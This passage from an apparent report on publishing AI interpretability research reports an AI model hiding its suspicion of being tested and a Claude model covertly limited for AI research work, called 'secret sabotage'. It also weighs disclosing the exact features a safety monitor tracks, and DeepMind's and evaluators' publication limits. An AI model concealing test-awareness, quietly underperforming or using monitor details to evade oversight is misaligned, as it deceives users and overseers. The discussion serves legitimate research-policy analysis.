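Barez and colleagues don't think the risk of misuse justifies restricting interpretability research. They argue that a better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence. They also argue that openness lets others check results, repeat them and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. In their view, the danger calls for care in how people evaluate and use the research.

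The argument for publishing is convincing for general methods but less so for the exact features that a working monitor tracks. Outsiders came so close to inventing SAEs and NLAs themselves that a company would have gained little time by keeping its versions secret. They are unlikely to discover a monitor's features by accident, though, and few need to know them.

Barez and colleagues want researchers who find a fault in a deployed model to help its developer fix it before they publish the details. They also suggest that developers test their safeguards against attackers who know exactly how they work. If a safeguard passes this test, publishing its design does little harm, and if it fails, it is already at risk from a leak. A company therefore has a better case for delaying publication while it repairs a fault than for keeping the result secret permanently.

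The concern about future models also applies more to details than to methods. A company can publish a detection method but withhold the prompts, layers and trained detectors it uses in its own audits. Keeping the method secret wouldn't keep it out of training data for long if outsiders published their own version. Secrecy might still be worthwhile for a method nobody else is close to finding, but a company can't easily tell whether it has one. Anthropic, for example, learned of Chalnev's work only while preparing its own paper.

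The commercial argument is harder for outsiders to judge. Information that a company regards as a trade secret may be what others need to assess a risk. This conflict is especially likely with interpretability findings, because they describe how a model works and sometimes what its developers trained it on. Anthropic found a reasonable compromise for the language-switching fault by describing the kind of training example that had caused it without releasing the training data.

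The argument that publishing takes too much staff time is strongest for large artifacts such as SAE suites, which take a lot of work to prepare and maintain. It is much weaker for a finding that staff have already written up to help decide whether to release a model, because most of the extra work would be removing sensitive details.

### Limits on publication since 2025

The best-documented change in a company's publication rules is Google DeepMind's. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report, the company introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper the rules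 were meant to protect the company's competitive edge.

The reported reasons for holding back papers are more worrying than the delay. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who say the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the published papers make Google's models look better than they are. Selective publication would be especially harmful in interpretability, where outsiders can't rerun the experiments to find out what is missing.

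It's unclear whether these rules affected interpretability. DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on SAEs just before the reports, but Gemma Scope 2 and Nanda's review of Anthropic's workspace paper came out afterwards. The rules evidently didn't stop the team from publishing, but outsiders couldn't tell if a paper had been delayed by six months or rejected.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability in its review of the companies' safety research. Repeating the count every year would help a little because it would show whether companies were publishing less, but they could publish more and still withhold unwelcome results.

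Anthropic has kept publishing interpretability research, but Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had covertly limited how far people could use the model for AI research. It dropped the policy in June 2026 after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The policy didn't stop anyone from publishing, but some of the people who maintain interpretability software now write code with Claude's help, and a hidden limit could have made their work worse without their knowing why.

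The latest dispute is about what outside evaluators may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI took a similar position a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators work.

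Another proposed rule would stop evaluators based at one company from working at a second one at the same time, which would make it harder to compare the internals of two companies' strongest models. If Anthropic found that Claude hides its suspicion of being tested, a team with access to both companies could run the same analysis on an OpenAI model to find out whether the problem is specific to Claude. Under the rule, a second team would have to do that work, and it would need a detailed account of the first team's methods, which the first company might have redacted.
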